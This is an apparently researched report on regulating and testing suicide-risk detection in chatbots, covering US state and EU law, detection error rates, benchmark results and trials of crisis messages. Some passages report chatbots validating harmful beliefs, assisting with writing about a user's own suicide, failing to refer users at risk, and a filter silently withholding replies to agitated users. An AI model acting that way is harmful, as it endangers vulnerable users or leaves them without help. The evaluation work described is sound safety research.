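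New York does not require a published protocol, an annual report or proof of effect. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law does not explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm, or what is reasonable beyond the referral. An operator whose classifier missed half of the users at risk could not tell from the law's text whether it had complied.

### State laws enacted in 2026

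*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists ten more states that had enacted chatbot laws by late August 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The laws have much the same basic structure, and *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) identifies scope as the most important difference. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly available AI service that mainly simulates human conversation, so the operator of a general-purpose platform cannot avoid those laws by arguing that its product is not a companion.

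MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that every companion chatbot law enacted by June required a crisis protocol that includes reasonable efforts to refer users to help. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the protocol to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend it to self-harm related to eating disorders. Each extension adds a condition that operators must detect, with its own base rate and errors. The duty to make reasonable efforts to refer users does not require operators to show that the referrals help.

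In October New York added a second law, which bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. One of them is encouraging self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Penalties could include shutting down the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

These are the main dates for a company planning a launch:

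| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | Connecticut's duty to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts |
| 1 January 2027 | The Oregon and Washington laws, and New York's ban on unsafe features for minors |
| 1 July 2027 | Annual reports under SB 243, and most duties under California's SB 1119 |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first tests of safety features with children and parents under SB 1119 |
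| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audits of existing chatbots under SB 1119 |

### California's SB 1119

SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, comes closest to requiring evidence. It applies to companion chatbots that children may use. It is officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT.

According to GovBuddy's text of *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluations, describe the methods and cite the benchmarks and research consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. All operators must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks they found.

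The law also requires a crisis protocol with a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked, connect the child directly to the 988 line or an equivalent, or do both. It must not notify the parent if that could put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child about any notice. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators would have to alert parents, but the law allows the helpline connection instead. If an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it no longer has that choice and must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

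Independent auditors must document the tests that the operator ran "to evaluate the efficacy of the mitigations adopted". Of these state provisions, this one comes closest to requiring proof that the mitigations work, but it sets no standard for the tests. An operator might satisfy it with a vignette test showing that the chatbot's replies match its policy. The operator must publish a high-level summary of the audit report, but the full report stays confidential. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032.

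The law does require one kind of test with real people. Every two years, operators must check with representative samples of children and parents that users can find and use the safety features. Such a test might have caught the problem Common Sense Media encountered, where newly linked accounts produced no alerts, but it would not show whether a working alert protects a child.

SB 1119 also awkwardly links crisis duties to device law. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the FDA regulates it as a device for that purpose. They must therefore recognise when a child is in imminent danger without letting the chatbot make a diagnosis. A referral should be safe, but telling a child "you are at high risk" would be closer to diagnosis.

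### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

No federal law imposes a general crisis duty on chatbots. By late August 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, while the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act had passed committee in the Senate. All three bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened a study of companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor their products for harm to children before and after launch. The FTC took almost four years to report on a similar study of social media, so this one may well continue for some time. The study could lead to enforcement, but it does not itself create a crisis duty or a standard of evidence.

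Congress could also override state laws. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked Congress to leave in place state rules that protect children from harmful chatbots. Such an exemption would protect SB 1119 better than SB 243 or New York's 2025 law, because the crisis duties in those two laws also cover adults.

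### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the European Commission has designated such a service as "very large", the company must assess the systemic risks the service creates, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. The company must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

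The company must then adopt mitigation measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the company must publish reports on its assessments and audits. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The word "effective" gives regulators grounds to ask whether a crisis feature works, but the Act does not specify what would count as proof. A platform could offer usage figures or expert opinion, and the Commission would have to decide whether to accept them. The Act also does not require platforms to scan for suicide risk, because it rules out any general obligation to monitor what users write.

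A data access provision may produce better evidence. It lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks and the effects of mitigation measures. They could ask, for example, how often reviewers considered an automated flag serious, but they could not obtain data on outcomes that the company never collected.

At the start of 2026 the Commission had not designated any stand-alone AI chatbot, though it was examining ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold. A designation limited to search could leave room for dispute over whether it covered private conversations on other subjects. Companies should check the Commission's current list, because the duties begin four months after it notifies a company of designation.

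A chatbot built into an already designated platform can come under the Act sooner. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X over its built-in chatbot, Grok, including whether X had assessed the risks before deploying it. The Commission could treat Meta AI the same way where it forms part of Instagram or Facebook.

### Data protection and Facebook's absence from the EU

A platform that looks more carefully for people at risk learns more about its users' mental health. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* raises this problem in California, where operators may have to analyse and keep sensitive information to meet their crisis duties. The EU has stricter limits on handling such information.

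The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice has held that sensitive information can include what a company infers, so a "possible suicide risk" label is probably health data even if the user never mentioned an illness. Three exceptions are the most relevant:

- *Explicit consent.* A user who enrols in a feature like Trusted Contact can give it. A company that wants to screen everyone would have to ask everyone and leave out those who refuse.
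- *Vital interests.* This exception covers emergencies, but only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It is hard to stretch to routine scanning of millions of people whom the company could have asked.
- *Substantial public interest.* This needs a basis in EU or national law. A statute like New York's might supply one, but the EU has no general equivalent.

As Marks pointed out, the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which could include sending the police but probably not showing a banner. A company can avoid this restriction through human review only if the reviewer actually makes the decision. Marks worried that moderators might contact the police because software had flagged someone, despite their own reservations.

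Before processing health data on a large scale, a company must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. This indirectly requires evidence, because it is difficult to argue that scanning is necessary to protect people without showing that it protects them. But the company writes the assessment itself and does not have to publish it.

These rules are the most likely reason Facebook left the EU out of its programme in 2017, though the company gave no reason in its announcement. In November 2020, Instagram brought a reduced version of its detection tools to Europe. The software could hide or remove posts about suicide and self-harm, but it did not refer them to human reviewers who could contact emergency services. Instagram attributed the omission to data protection concerns, which it was discussing with the Irish regulator. Doubts about whether wellness checks worked do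 not seem to have influenced the decision.

### What the lawsuits press companies to deploy

Families and state governments are also suing companies. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 and asked the court to make it add parental controls and automatically end conversations about self-harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls with distress alerts the following month. Levy reports that eight states sued the company in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults.

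The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists deaths that families or others have blamed on a chatbot. In one case, it notes, a man told ChatGPT about his preparations and the conversation was not escalated to the authorities. A company reading that list would conclude that it should detect more cases and alert more people.

A missed crisis can end in a death and a lawsuit, while the harm from a false alarm is unlikely to reach a court. SB 1119 adds to this imbalance by letting families sue over harm caused by an inadequate crisis protocol. This gives companies a reason to lower their thresholds for intervening and add stronger responses, whether or not these changes do more good than harm. Testing also carries legal risk because plaintiffs can use unfavourable results against a company, but sound evidence would help it show that it acted reasonably.

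### Required now, tested later

Under device-style rules, a company waits to launch until a reviewer has accepted its evidence. SB 243 and New York's 2025 law instead prohibit a company from running a companion chatbot without a crisis response. If the FDA decided that a helpline notification was a device, an operator might have to show it under state law and withhold it under federal law.

State crisis duties are unlikely to collide with federal device law, because a simple helpline notice is probably not a device, and federal law would normally prevail. SB 1119 expressly does not require operators to violate federal law. The practical conflict concerns stronger responses, where California and New York leave companies more freedom than headlines suggest. Neither state requires a company to call the police, and in an imminent crisis SB 1119 lets a company connect the user directly to a helpline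 instead of alerting a parent. A company can therefore comply with a mild response and hold back a more intrusive one until it has tested it.

California came close to a much more prescriptive rule. *AB 1988* (GovBuddy, 2026) would have required a warning after a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. An earlier version set the pause at 20 minutes. The bill's findings justified the pause with research on pauses in crisis counselling, but a counsellor stays with the person during a pause, while a chatbot that stops replying may leave someone alone, waiting for a moderator. That might prompt some users to call a helpline and make others feel abandoned. The bill's author cancelled its Senate committee hearings in June 2026, and it did not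 advance. If it had passed, every operator would have had to impose the pause before anyone knew which reaction was more common.

### Whether a mandate leaves room for a comparison group

SB 243 requires a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts. A trial that withheld the referral from some Californian users would break the law, even with an ethics committee's approval. SB 243, SB 1119 and New York's 2025 law contain no exception for research.

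The laws require a referral but leave much of its wording, timing and design open, so a company can still compare two responses that both comply. For example, it could randomly assign users to its ordinary notice or to the same notice with a safety-planning tool. This would show whether the tool adds any benefit, but not whether the notice itself helps, because everyone in the trial would receive it.

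SB 1119 allows a more informative comparison, probably by accident. Since either response to an imminent threat is lawful, an operator could compare a direct helpline connection alone with the same connection plus a notice to the parent. The trial would need ethical review and close supervision, and the operator would have to notify parents of any child it knew had seriously self-harmed. But the trial would test the response most in doubt, and no child would go without help.

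Comparing states with and without a mandate is less promising because companies often launch features nationwide and states differ in many other ways that affect suicide. Legislators could solve the problem by letting approved trials vary the required response for a limited period, provided the company publishes the results. AB 1988 would have suited such a clause, since a trial could have compared the pause with an ordinary referral before the state imposed it on everyone.

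## Measuring detection errors before launch

California's SB 243 requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods but does not define those methods, so a company has to design its own test. It can compare the detector's flags with an independent judgement of the same conversations, but it is harder to decide who counts as being at risk and how closely the test conversations must resemble the ones the detector will screen after launch.

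### What counts as a true case

The same detector can look excellent or poor depending on the definition of a true case. Testers have three main options:

| A true case is someone who... | How testers find out | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| writes something that expresses suicidal thoughts or intent | Trained readers label the messages | The system recognises what people write |
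| is in danger, in a clinician's judgement | Clinicians assess the person, or at least the whole conversation | The system identifies people who need urgent attention |
| later attempts suicide | Researchers follow people up or obtain health records | The system predicts attempts |

The definition of a detection error should match the response that the detection triggers. Labelled messages are a fair test for a helpline banner, but a company planning to alert a parent or the police should compare its flags with clinicians' assessments. A company that claims to predict suicide attempts needs data on later attempts, even though these data are the most expensive to collect.

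Clinical judgement is an uncertain standard for measuring detection errors. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling*, used 5,992 text conversations from SafeUT, a Utah-based crisis service whose counsellors had rated each client's risk. Their classifier found 62% of the clients whom counsellors had rated as higher risk and cleared 93% of the others. Reviewers then reread the apparent errors. They sided with the classifier in 47% of the 32 conversations where it had apparently missed a higher-risk client, and found signs of suicidality in 61% of the 33 it had apparently flagged by mistake.

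Counsellors texting with several people at once can overlook a risk or forget to record it, so some of these errors were probably theirs. But the reviewers read only the conversations where classifier and counsellor disagreed, so they could not find cases that both had got wrong. The classifier could also read a trained counsellor's messages, an advantage that a chatbot company's classifier would lack.

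A company can make its standard more reliable by having at least two clinicians rate each case without seeing the detector's output, asking a third to settle disagreements, and publishing how often the first two agreed.

### Recognising distress and predicting attempts

A detector may recognise suicidal messages very well but still predict suicide attempts poorly. On the US figures Marks cites, even a perfect detector of serious suicidal thoughts would flag about seven people for each one who attempted suicide that year.

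Suicide attempts are hard to predict. In 2019 Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models for predicting suicide attempts and deaths. Most classified people well overall, but most also had a positive predictive value of 1% or less for deaths.

Newer methods have the same difficulty. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies of algorithms that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. In the samples studied, the positive predictive value ranged from 6% to 17%. For populations where these outcomes are rare, the researchers estimated it at 0.1%, or one true case in every 1,000 people flagged.

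The positive likelihood ratio allows a comparison of the two tasks that doesn't depend on the base rate. It is the sensitivity divided by the share of non-cases that the system flags, and it gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a true case. It was between 6.5 and 9.9 for the algorithms in the meta-analysis, and 32 for a classifier that the peer support service Koko used to recognise crisis posts.

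People may tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else, so a classifier that reads those conversations might predict suicide attempts better than earlier algorithms did. To find out, a company would have to track what later happened to users, and none of the large AI companies appears to have published such a study.

### Koko's classifier in the test and in use

Claude's banner now offers a safety-planning tool from Koko, which ran an anonymous peer support app in 2017. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) mainly tested the app's response to people in crisis, but it also reported the accuracy of the app's detection. Morris co-founded Koko.

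Trained coders labelled more than 10,000 posts. They counted a post as a crisis if it suggested a possible risk of serious, imminent physical harm, whether self-inflicted or from abuse by someone else. Measured against those labels, the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.64, a specificity of 0.98 and a positive predictive value of 0.90.

It would be easy to conclude that nine out of ten flags on the app were right. But the figure of 0.90 holds only where crisis posts are as common as they were in the labelled sample, as the formula shows:

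*positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]*

If the three published figures are exact, about 22% of the labelled posts must have been true cases. Test samples often contain a high share of true cases because testers need enough of them to measure sensitivity.

Crises were much rarer in ordinary use than in the test. During the study, 29,304 people posted on the app, and Koko flagged 5.4% of them. If detection was as accurate as in the test, about 5.5% of all the people who posted were true cases, as were about 65% of those flagged (the positive predictive value).

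Koko also asked the 1,580 flagged users whether they were in a crisis, and 65.5% said they were. This is close to the calculated 65%, but partly by luck. Another 264 users said they had been writing about someone else, which the coders may or may not have counted as a crisis. The remaining 281 said the system had misclassified them, but some of these denials are doubtful, because 41% of those who answered a later survey reported using a crisis service.

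The 65% is approximate for two other reasons. Koko measured accuracy per post but counted flags per user, and someone who posts often has more chances to be flagged. Three human moderators reviewed a post whenever the classifier's confidence was 0.95 or lower, so the flags did not come from software alone.

The published accuracy figures do not quite fit together. Koko's overall accuracy and its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged posts that were not crises, were both 0.93. Those numbers fit better with a base rate of about 17% and a specificity just under 0.985, which rounds to 0.98. If so, the positive predictive value in use was about 74%.

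### The same accuracy on a general-purpose platform

Koko's users came to the app for emotional support, so a fairly high share of them were in crisis. That share is much lower among users of a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose a company used a classifier with Koko's accuracy on a chatbot where 0.15% of users are true cases, as in OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT. Every million users would include 1,500 true cases and 998,500 other people.

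| Specificity | True cases flagged | True cases missed | People flagged by mistake | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 960 | 540 | about 20,000 | 4.6% |
| 0.985 | 960 | 540 | about 15,000 | 6.0% |
| 0.999 | 960 | 540 | about 1,000 | 49% |

At a specificity of 0.98, about 21 of every 22 flags would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a banner, but if the company sent police in response to the same flags, they would make about 20,000 unneeded visits to reach 960 people.

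Raising specificity from 98% to 99.9% removes 95% of the mistaken flags. Even at 99.9%, a platform with a billion weekly users would flag about a million people by mistake each week.

The table holds sensitivity constant, which is optimistic, because a higher threshold normally misses more true cases. Broadbent and colleagues also tested a simpler model, which had higher specificity than their main one (98% vs. 93%) but found fewer of the higher-risk clients (40% vs. 62%). If reaching 99.9% specificity reduced sensitivity to 40% on the general-purpose platform, the system would flag 600 true cases per million users and miss 900.

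These figures do not estimate ChatGPT's error rate. Koko's classifier dates from 2017, and current ones may be far more accurate. The base rate is also uncertain, so a company doing this calculation for its own product should try several base rates and check whether its planned response would still be acceptable at the lowest one.

### Finding the missed cases

Reviewers can find mistaken flags by reading what the system flagged. Missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among all the unflagged users. In the example above, about one in every 1,800 unflagged users is a missed case, so clinicians sampling at random would have to read roughly 90,000 users' conversations to find 50 missed cases.

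Testers can sample more efficiently by drawing mostly from conversations that scored just below the threshold or that a second detector flagged, and adding a smaller random sample of the rest. They then weight each group by its share of the population. The random sample matters because both detectors can miss the same people.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, used a second detector to look for risks that Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, had missed. An AI judge checked 20,000 real conversations, from users who had agreed to the use of their data, for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Clinical psychologists then read conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's safety classifier had not. They found no conversations in which a user at risk of suicide had received no crisis resources, and three in which a user at risk of self-harm had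 received none.

The researchers acknowledge that three is a minimum, because the psychologists did not read a random sample of the conversations that the judge had cleared. In the second half of the study, the psychologists read only conversations that the judge had flagged in at least three of four runs. Four of the six researchers, including the lead author, worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Even so, this check is more informative than counting flags, and any company with consenting test users could run it before a full launch.

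The number of test cases limits how precise the results can be. If a detector finds 64 of 100 true cases, its real sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 73%. If it finds 640 of 1,000, the range narrows to 61% to 67%. High specificity also takes a large sample to establish. A detector that makes no mistakes on 3,000 people who are not at risk could still wrongly flag up to about one in 1,000 such people.

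### What recent vignette tests have found

A company can run vignette tests before a product has any users, and outside groups published several large ones in 2026. Most of these tests grade replies, so they assess detection and response together and do not measure the accuracy of a separate classifier.

Leading models now usually handle an obvious crisis fairly well. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 AI model versions. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They did worse when the distress was part of a practical task, and some would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. The company Mpathic found a similar difference in 300 role plays designed by clinicians. Models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear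 cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

A model may recognise a crisis and still leave out part of the help it should offer. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations and revised a checklist for each, which set out what a good final reply should contain and the weight of each item. A panel of three AI judges marked the replies. The median model earned 71% of the available marks and the best earned 88%.

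In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the steps that the clinicians had specified for getting the user to help. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations. The model named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% of them and offered some route to human help in 94.5%, though most of that guidance was incomplete or overly general. In the remaining 5.5%, it offered no route to human help. That is about 2% of all the conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis.

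The same test revealed a poorly targeted safety filter. One model returned no reply in 7.5% of the conversations. This happened in 34% of conversations with a pattern of escalation, where users were agitated, but in less than 1% of those about planning suicide. A test that checked only for harmful replies would have counted each missing reply as a success.

Crisis banners can also appear unpredictably. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined the health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The test included 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. A banner linking to the 988 line appeared for only four of the 14 cases. It appeared less reliably for patients who had a specific method in mind than for one who did not.

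For one of these patients, the banner appeared in all 16 versions but disappeared from all 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which did not make the patient any less suicidal. ChatGPT Health still advised this patient to see a professional within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable, so the failure was limited to the missing link to immediate help. A company could find such faults with little effort by adding irrelevant details to its test conversations and checking whether the outcome changes.

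Companion apps did much worse than general-purpose chatbots in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The researchers held 960 simulated 20-turn conversations with the public versions of six products. Coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4% for the companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and 82.9% for the four general-purpose chatbots. Character.AI fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, depending on the character, but in only 17% to 28% of those about planning suicide.

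Recognising risk also did little to protect users in some products. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. A report that gave only recognition rates would make Grok look safe.

### How far to trust the AI judges

AI models grade most of these tests, so a company relying on the scores needs to know how often those models are wrong. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked this for VERA-MH in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. VERA-MH is an open-source test developed at Spring Health, a mental health company that employed all of the researchers. They simulated 90 conversations between AI-generated users and three chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, including whether the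 chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human care. An AI judge rated the same conversations using the same scoring guide.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the AI judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. This is good enough for comparing chatbots, but less reassuring for finding rare, serious failures. The judge caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians considered potentially harmful, depending on which model was used. The clinicians disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, most often between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

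Rein and colleagues also compared their AI judges with clinicians and found good agreement on individual criteria. But longer replies tended to score higher, perhaps because they have more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers adjusted for length, the top model fell to seventh place. Very long replies may score well on a checklist but be less suitable for someone in distress. In the companion study, six outside experts reviewed the definitions that the AI judge applied, but not the labels it gave the conversations.

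### What vignette tests miss

Vignette tests reveal very little about specificity because nearly all the simulated users are in distress. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations in this field have focused on emergencies, and presents a broader benchmark developed with more than 80 mental health experts. A chatbot that gave everyone a helpline number, even users asking for a recipe, would lose no marks for it on DistressBench. To measure mistaken flags, a company needs a large sample of ordinary conversations that includes many difficult cases, such as song lyrics, history homework, crime fiction and dark jokes.

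Simulated users may also communicate differently from real ones. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5. The researchers had instructed some simulated users to speak openly about suicidal thoughts and others only to hint at them, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of openness only 36.5% of the time. The test can't show how well a chatbot picks up hints if the simulated users don't reliably give them.

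Most of the test conversations are short. In DistressBench, nearly all the longer ones contain three user messages, which the clinicians wrote in advance, so the user can't react to what the chatbot says. The same team separately ran 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one model, and recorded at least one violation in 18 of them. The testers were trying to provoke failures, so this result doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. It does show that a chatbot that behaves well for three messages may not keep doing so in a much longer conversation.

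Many testers also send their messages directly to the underlying model rather than through the consumer app. Transluce had special access to both and found that, apart from banners, the apps were not generally safer than the models. Testing the model alone is therefore a fair guide to the wording of the app's replies, but it cannot show whether a banner appears or an alert goes out.

Failure rates in tests can differ greatly from those in real use. Stamatis and colleagues found far more failures when they gave Ash four published sets of test prompts than when they examined its real conversations. They concluded that developers should monitor real use continuously instead of relying on a limited set of benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because Ash had its safety classifier in real use but not in the prompt tests.

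They also measured how often a model directly answered 30 questions related to suicide. GPT-5's average of 54% across all the questions is less alarming than it sounds, because the pattern of its answers was largely sensible. It directly answered every question that clinicians had rated as very low risk and none that they had rated as very high risk.

OpenAI made a similar objection to the ChatGPT Health study. According to Medical Brief, a spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use the feature. The objection is fair in that 14 written cases cannot establish how often the crisis banner fails in practice, but it does not explain why normal laboratory results should make the banner disappear.

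### Errors by language and group

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose English speakers account for 80% of the true cases on a platform. If the detector finds 70% of them but only 40% of the true cases in other languages, its overall sensitivity is still 64%.

Published tests offer little help in comparing detection errors between groups of users. DistressBench covers only English and assumes that users have access to US crisis services. The simulated users in the Singapore study were designed for a setting where people speak English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, but Liao and colleagues do not break down their main results by language. Koko's app was anonymous and recorded no age, gender or location, so the company could not have compared errors between those groups.

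The evidence on age, race and sex is also weak. Models scored almost the same on DistressBench for users under 18 (70.7%) as for adults (71.0%), but the checklists did not cover the different help that a minor may need. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex on how urgently ChatGPT Health advised patients to seek care. However, their data were compatible with Black patients getting insufficiently urgent advice anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often than white patients. A finding of no significant difference is reassuring only if the study was large enough to detect a difference that would matter. Most of the cases also concerned physical illness.

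A company should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each major language and age group it plans to serve. Each group needs its own sample of true cases, and 100 cases would estimate sensitivity only to within about nine percentage points. Fluent speakers should write or collect the messages, because translations from English are unlikely to include the slang and indirect phrases that people use about suicide in other languages. If a company can't assemble an adequate sample for a language, it can launch only a banner in that language and hold back the alerts.

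Even if a detector were equally accurate for every group, its flags would be less reliable in groups where true cases are rarer. With Koko's published sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be about 14% in a group where 0.5% of people are true cases, but less than 2% in a group where 0.05% are. A parent in the second group who received an alert would have much less reason to believe it.

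### What human review adds

At a specificity of 0.98, the general-purpose platform in the earlier example would produce about 21,000 flags per million users. Suppose human reviewers rejected 95% of the mistaken flags and kept 90% of the true ones. About 860 true flags and 1,000 mistaken ones would remain, and the positive predictive value would rise from under 5% to 46%.

Sensitivity would fall at the same time, from 64% to 58%, because the reviewers would wrongly dismiss 96 people in danger and never see the 540 the software had missed. Review reduces missed cases only if the company also lowers the classifier's threshold and relies on the reviewers to catch the extra false alarms.

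The reviewers' accuracy in this example is an assumption, but a company can measure its own reviewers' accuracy before launch. It can give them a mix of flagged and unflagged conversations that clinicians have already assessed, without telling them which were flagged. The mix should include unflagged conversations because reviewers who know that software has flagged every case may defer to it, as Marks feared Facebook's moderators would. The company should also test reviewers in each language and under the time pressure they will face at work.

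Koko's moderators took 77 seconds on average to return a judgement, but they were judging short posts. Reviewing a long chatbot conversation will take longer, and a person in danger may have to wait. On a platform with a billion weekly users, 21,000 flags per million users would mean 21 million flags a week. At one minute per flag, reviewing them would require about 8,700 full-time reviewers, or about 800 if the specificity were 0.999.

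## Testing whether the response helps

A company whose detector works still has to find out whether its response helps the people the detector flags. Researchers have run randomised trials of the milder responses, such as automated messages that encourage people to contact a helpline, with mixed results. In one very large trial, patients offered a short online course in coping skills harmed themselves more often than patients offered nothing extra. Researchers know much less about police visits and alerts to relatives, which can do the most damage when they go wrong.

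### Koko's message to reluctant users

A barrier reduction intervention is a short automated message that answers a person's stated reason for not contacting a crisis service. Koko tested one on the 1,580 users its peer support app had flagged in 2017. Koko had randomly assigned every user to one of two groups when they opened an account, and it relied on the app's general terms of use for consent.

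All the flagged users saw a list of crisis services. The 805 in the comparison group then carried on using the app. The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to use the services. About a fifth answered "very likely" and skipped the messages that followed. The rest could open a menu of five common reasons for hesitating and read two or three sentences about each. Jaroszewski and colleagues report that 53.1% of the reluctant users just wanted to chat and 42.5% did not want the police called. Koko addressed the worry about the police by explaining that fewer than 1% of helpline calls lead to a visit from emergency services.

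Koko later asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Users typically replied about 11 hours after seeing the list. Among those who replied, 48.9% of users who had been offered the messages said yes, compared with 39.8% of the comparison group.

However, only 41.3% of the flagged users replied. If everyone who did not reply is counted as not having used a service, the rates fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. The paper gives the ratio of these rates as 1.20, but it is 1.27. The 1.20 is probably a mistake, because the percentages match another published figure, which is that Koko would have to offer the messages to about 23 flagged users for one more to report using a service.

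Counting non-responders as non-users is fair only if non-responders in both groups used services at the same rate, even though the method looks cautious. If 30% of the non-responders offered the messages had used a service, compared with 37% of those in the comparison group, the overall rates would be equal and the benefit would disappear. Nobody knows whether the groups differed in this way. But the app had just asked users in one group to be honest about their intentions, which might have made them more likely to reply later or to say they had used a service.

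The trial also can't show that the messages themselves made the difference. The researchers asked only one group how likely they were to use the services, and the question alone may have prompted some people to contact the services. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking everyone in future trials.

### The Dutch helpline trial

A Dutch trial avoided that problem and recorded what people did as well as what they said. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the national suicide prevention helpline. About 70% score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

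Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited visitors to the helpline's website who were 16 or over, had severe suicidal thoughts and were not very likely to make contact. They randomly assigned 1,222 people to two groups and asked everyone why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. One group then read the website's general advice. The other read a response to the reason they had given, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone had to choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

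The tailored message did not increase clicks. Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read it chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice. Allowing for chance, the true rate with the message could be from about 26% to 40%. A small benefit therefore remains possible, but an improvement as large as Koko's users reported is unlikely. Slightly more people dropped out of the message group (40% vs. 34%), perhaps because they had more to read.

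People who had read the tailored message did rate themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether any of them called. The researchers find the result encouraging, but it deserves little weight compared with the clicks. The messages changed people's answers in both trials, but didn't change their behavior in the one trial that also recorded an action.

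The comparison group's result may be more useful to a platform. More than a third of these reluctant visitors clicked through to the helpline after reading only the standard advice, whereas fewer than 10% of the website's test-takers normally reach the contact page. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because those in the trial had agreed to take part in research and many others dropped out. But making people choose between leaving and getting help may matter more than the wording before the choice. A company could test this in its own trial.

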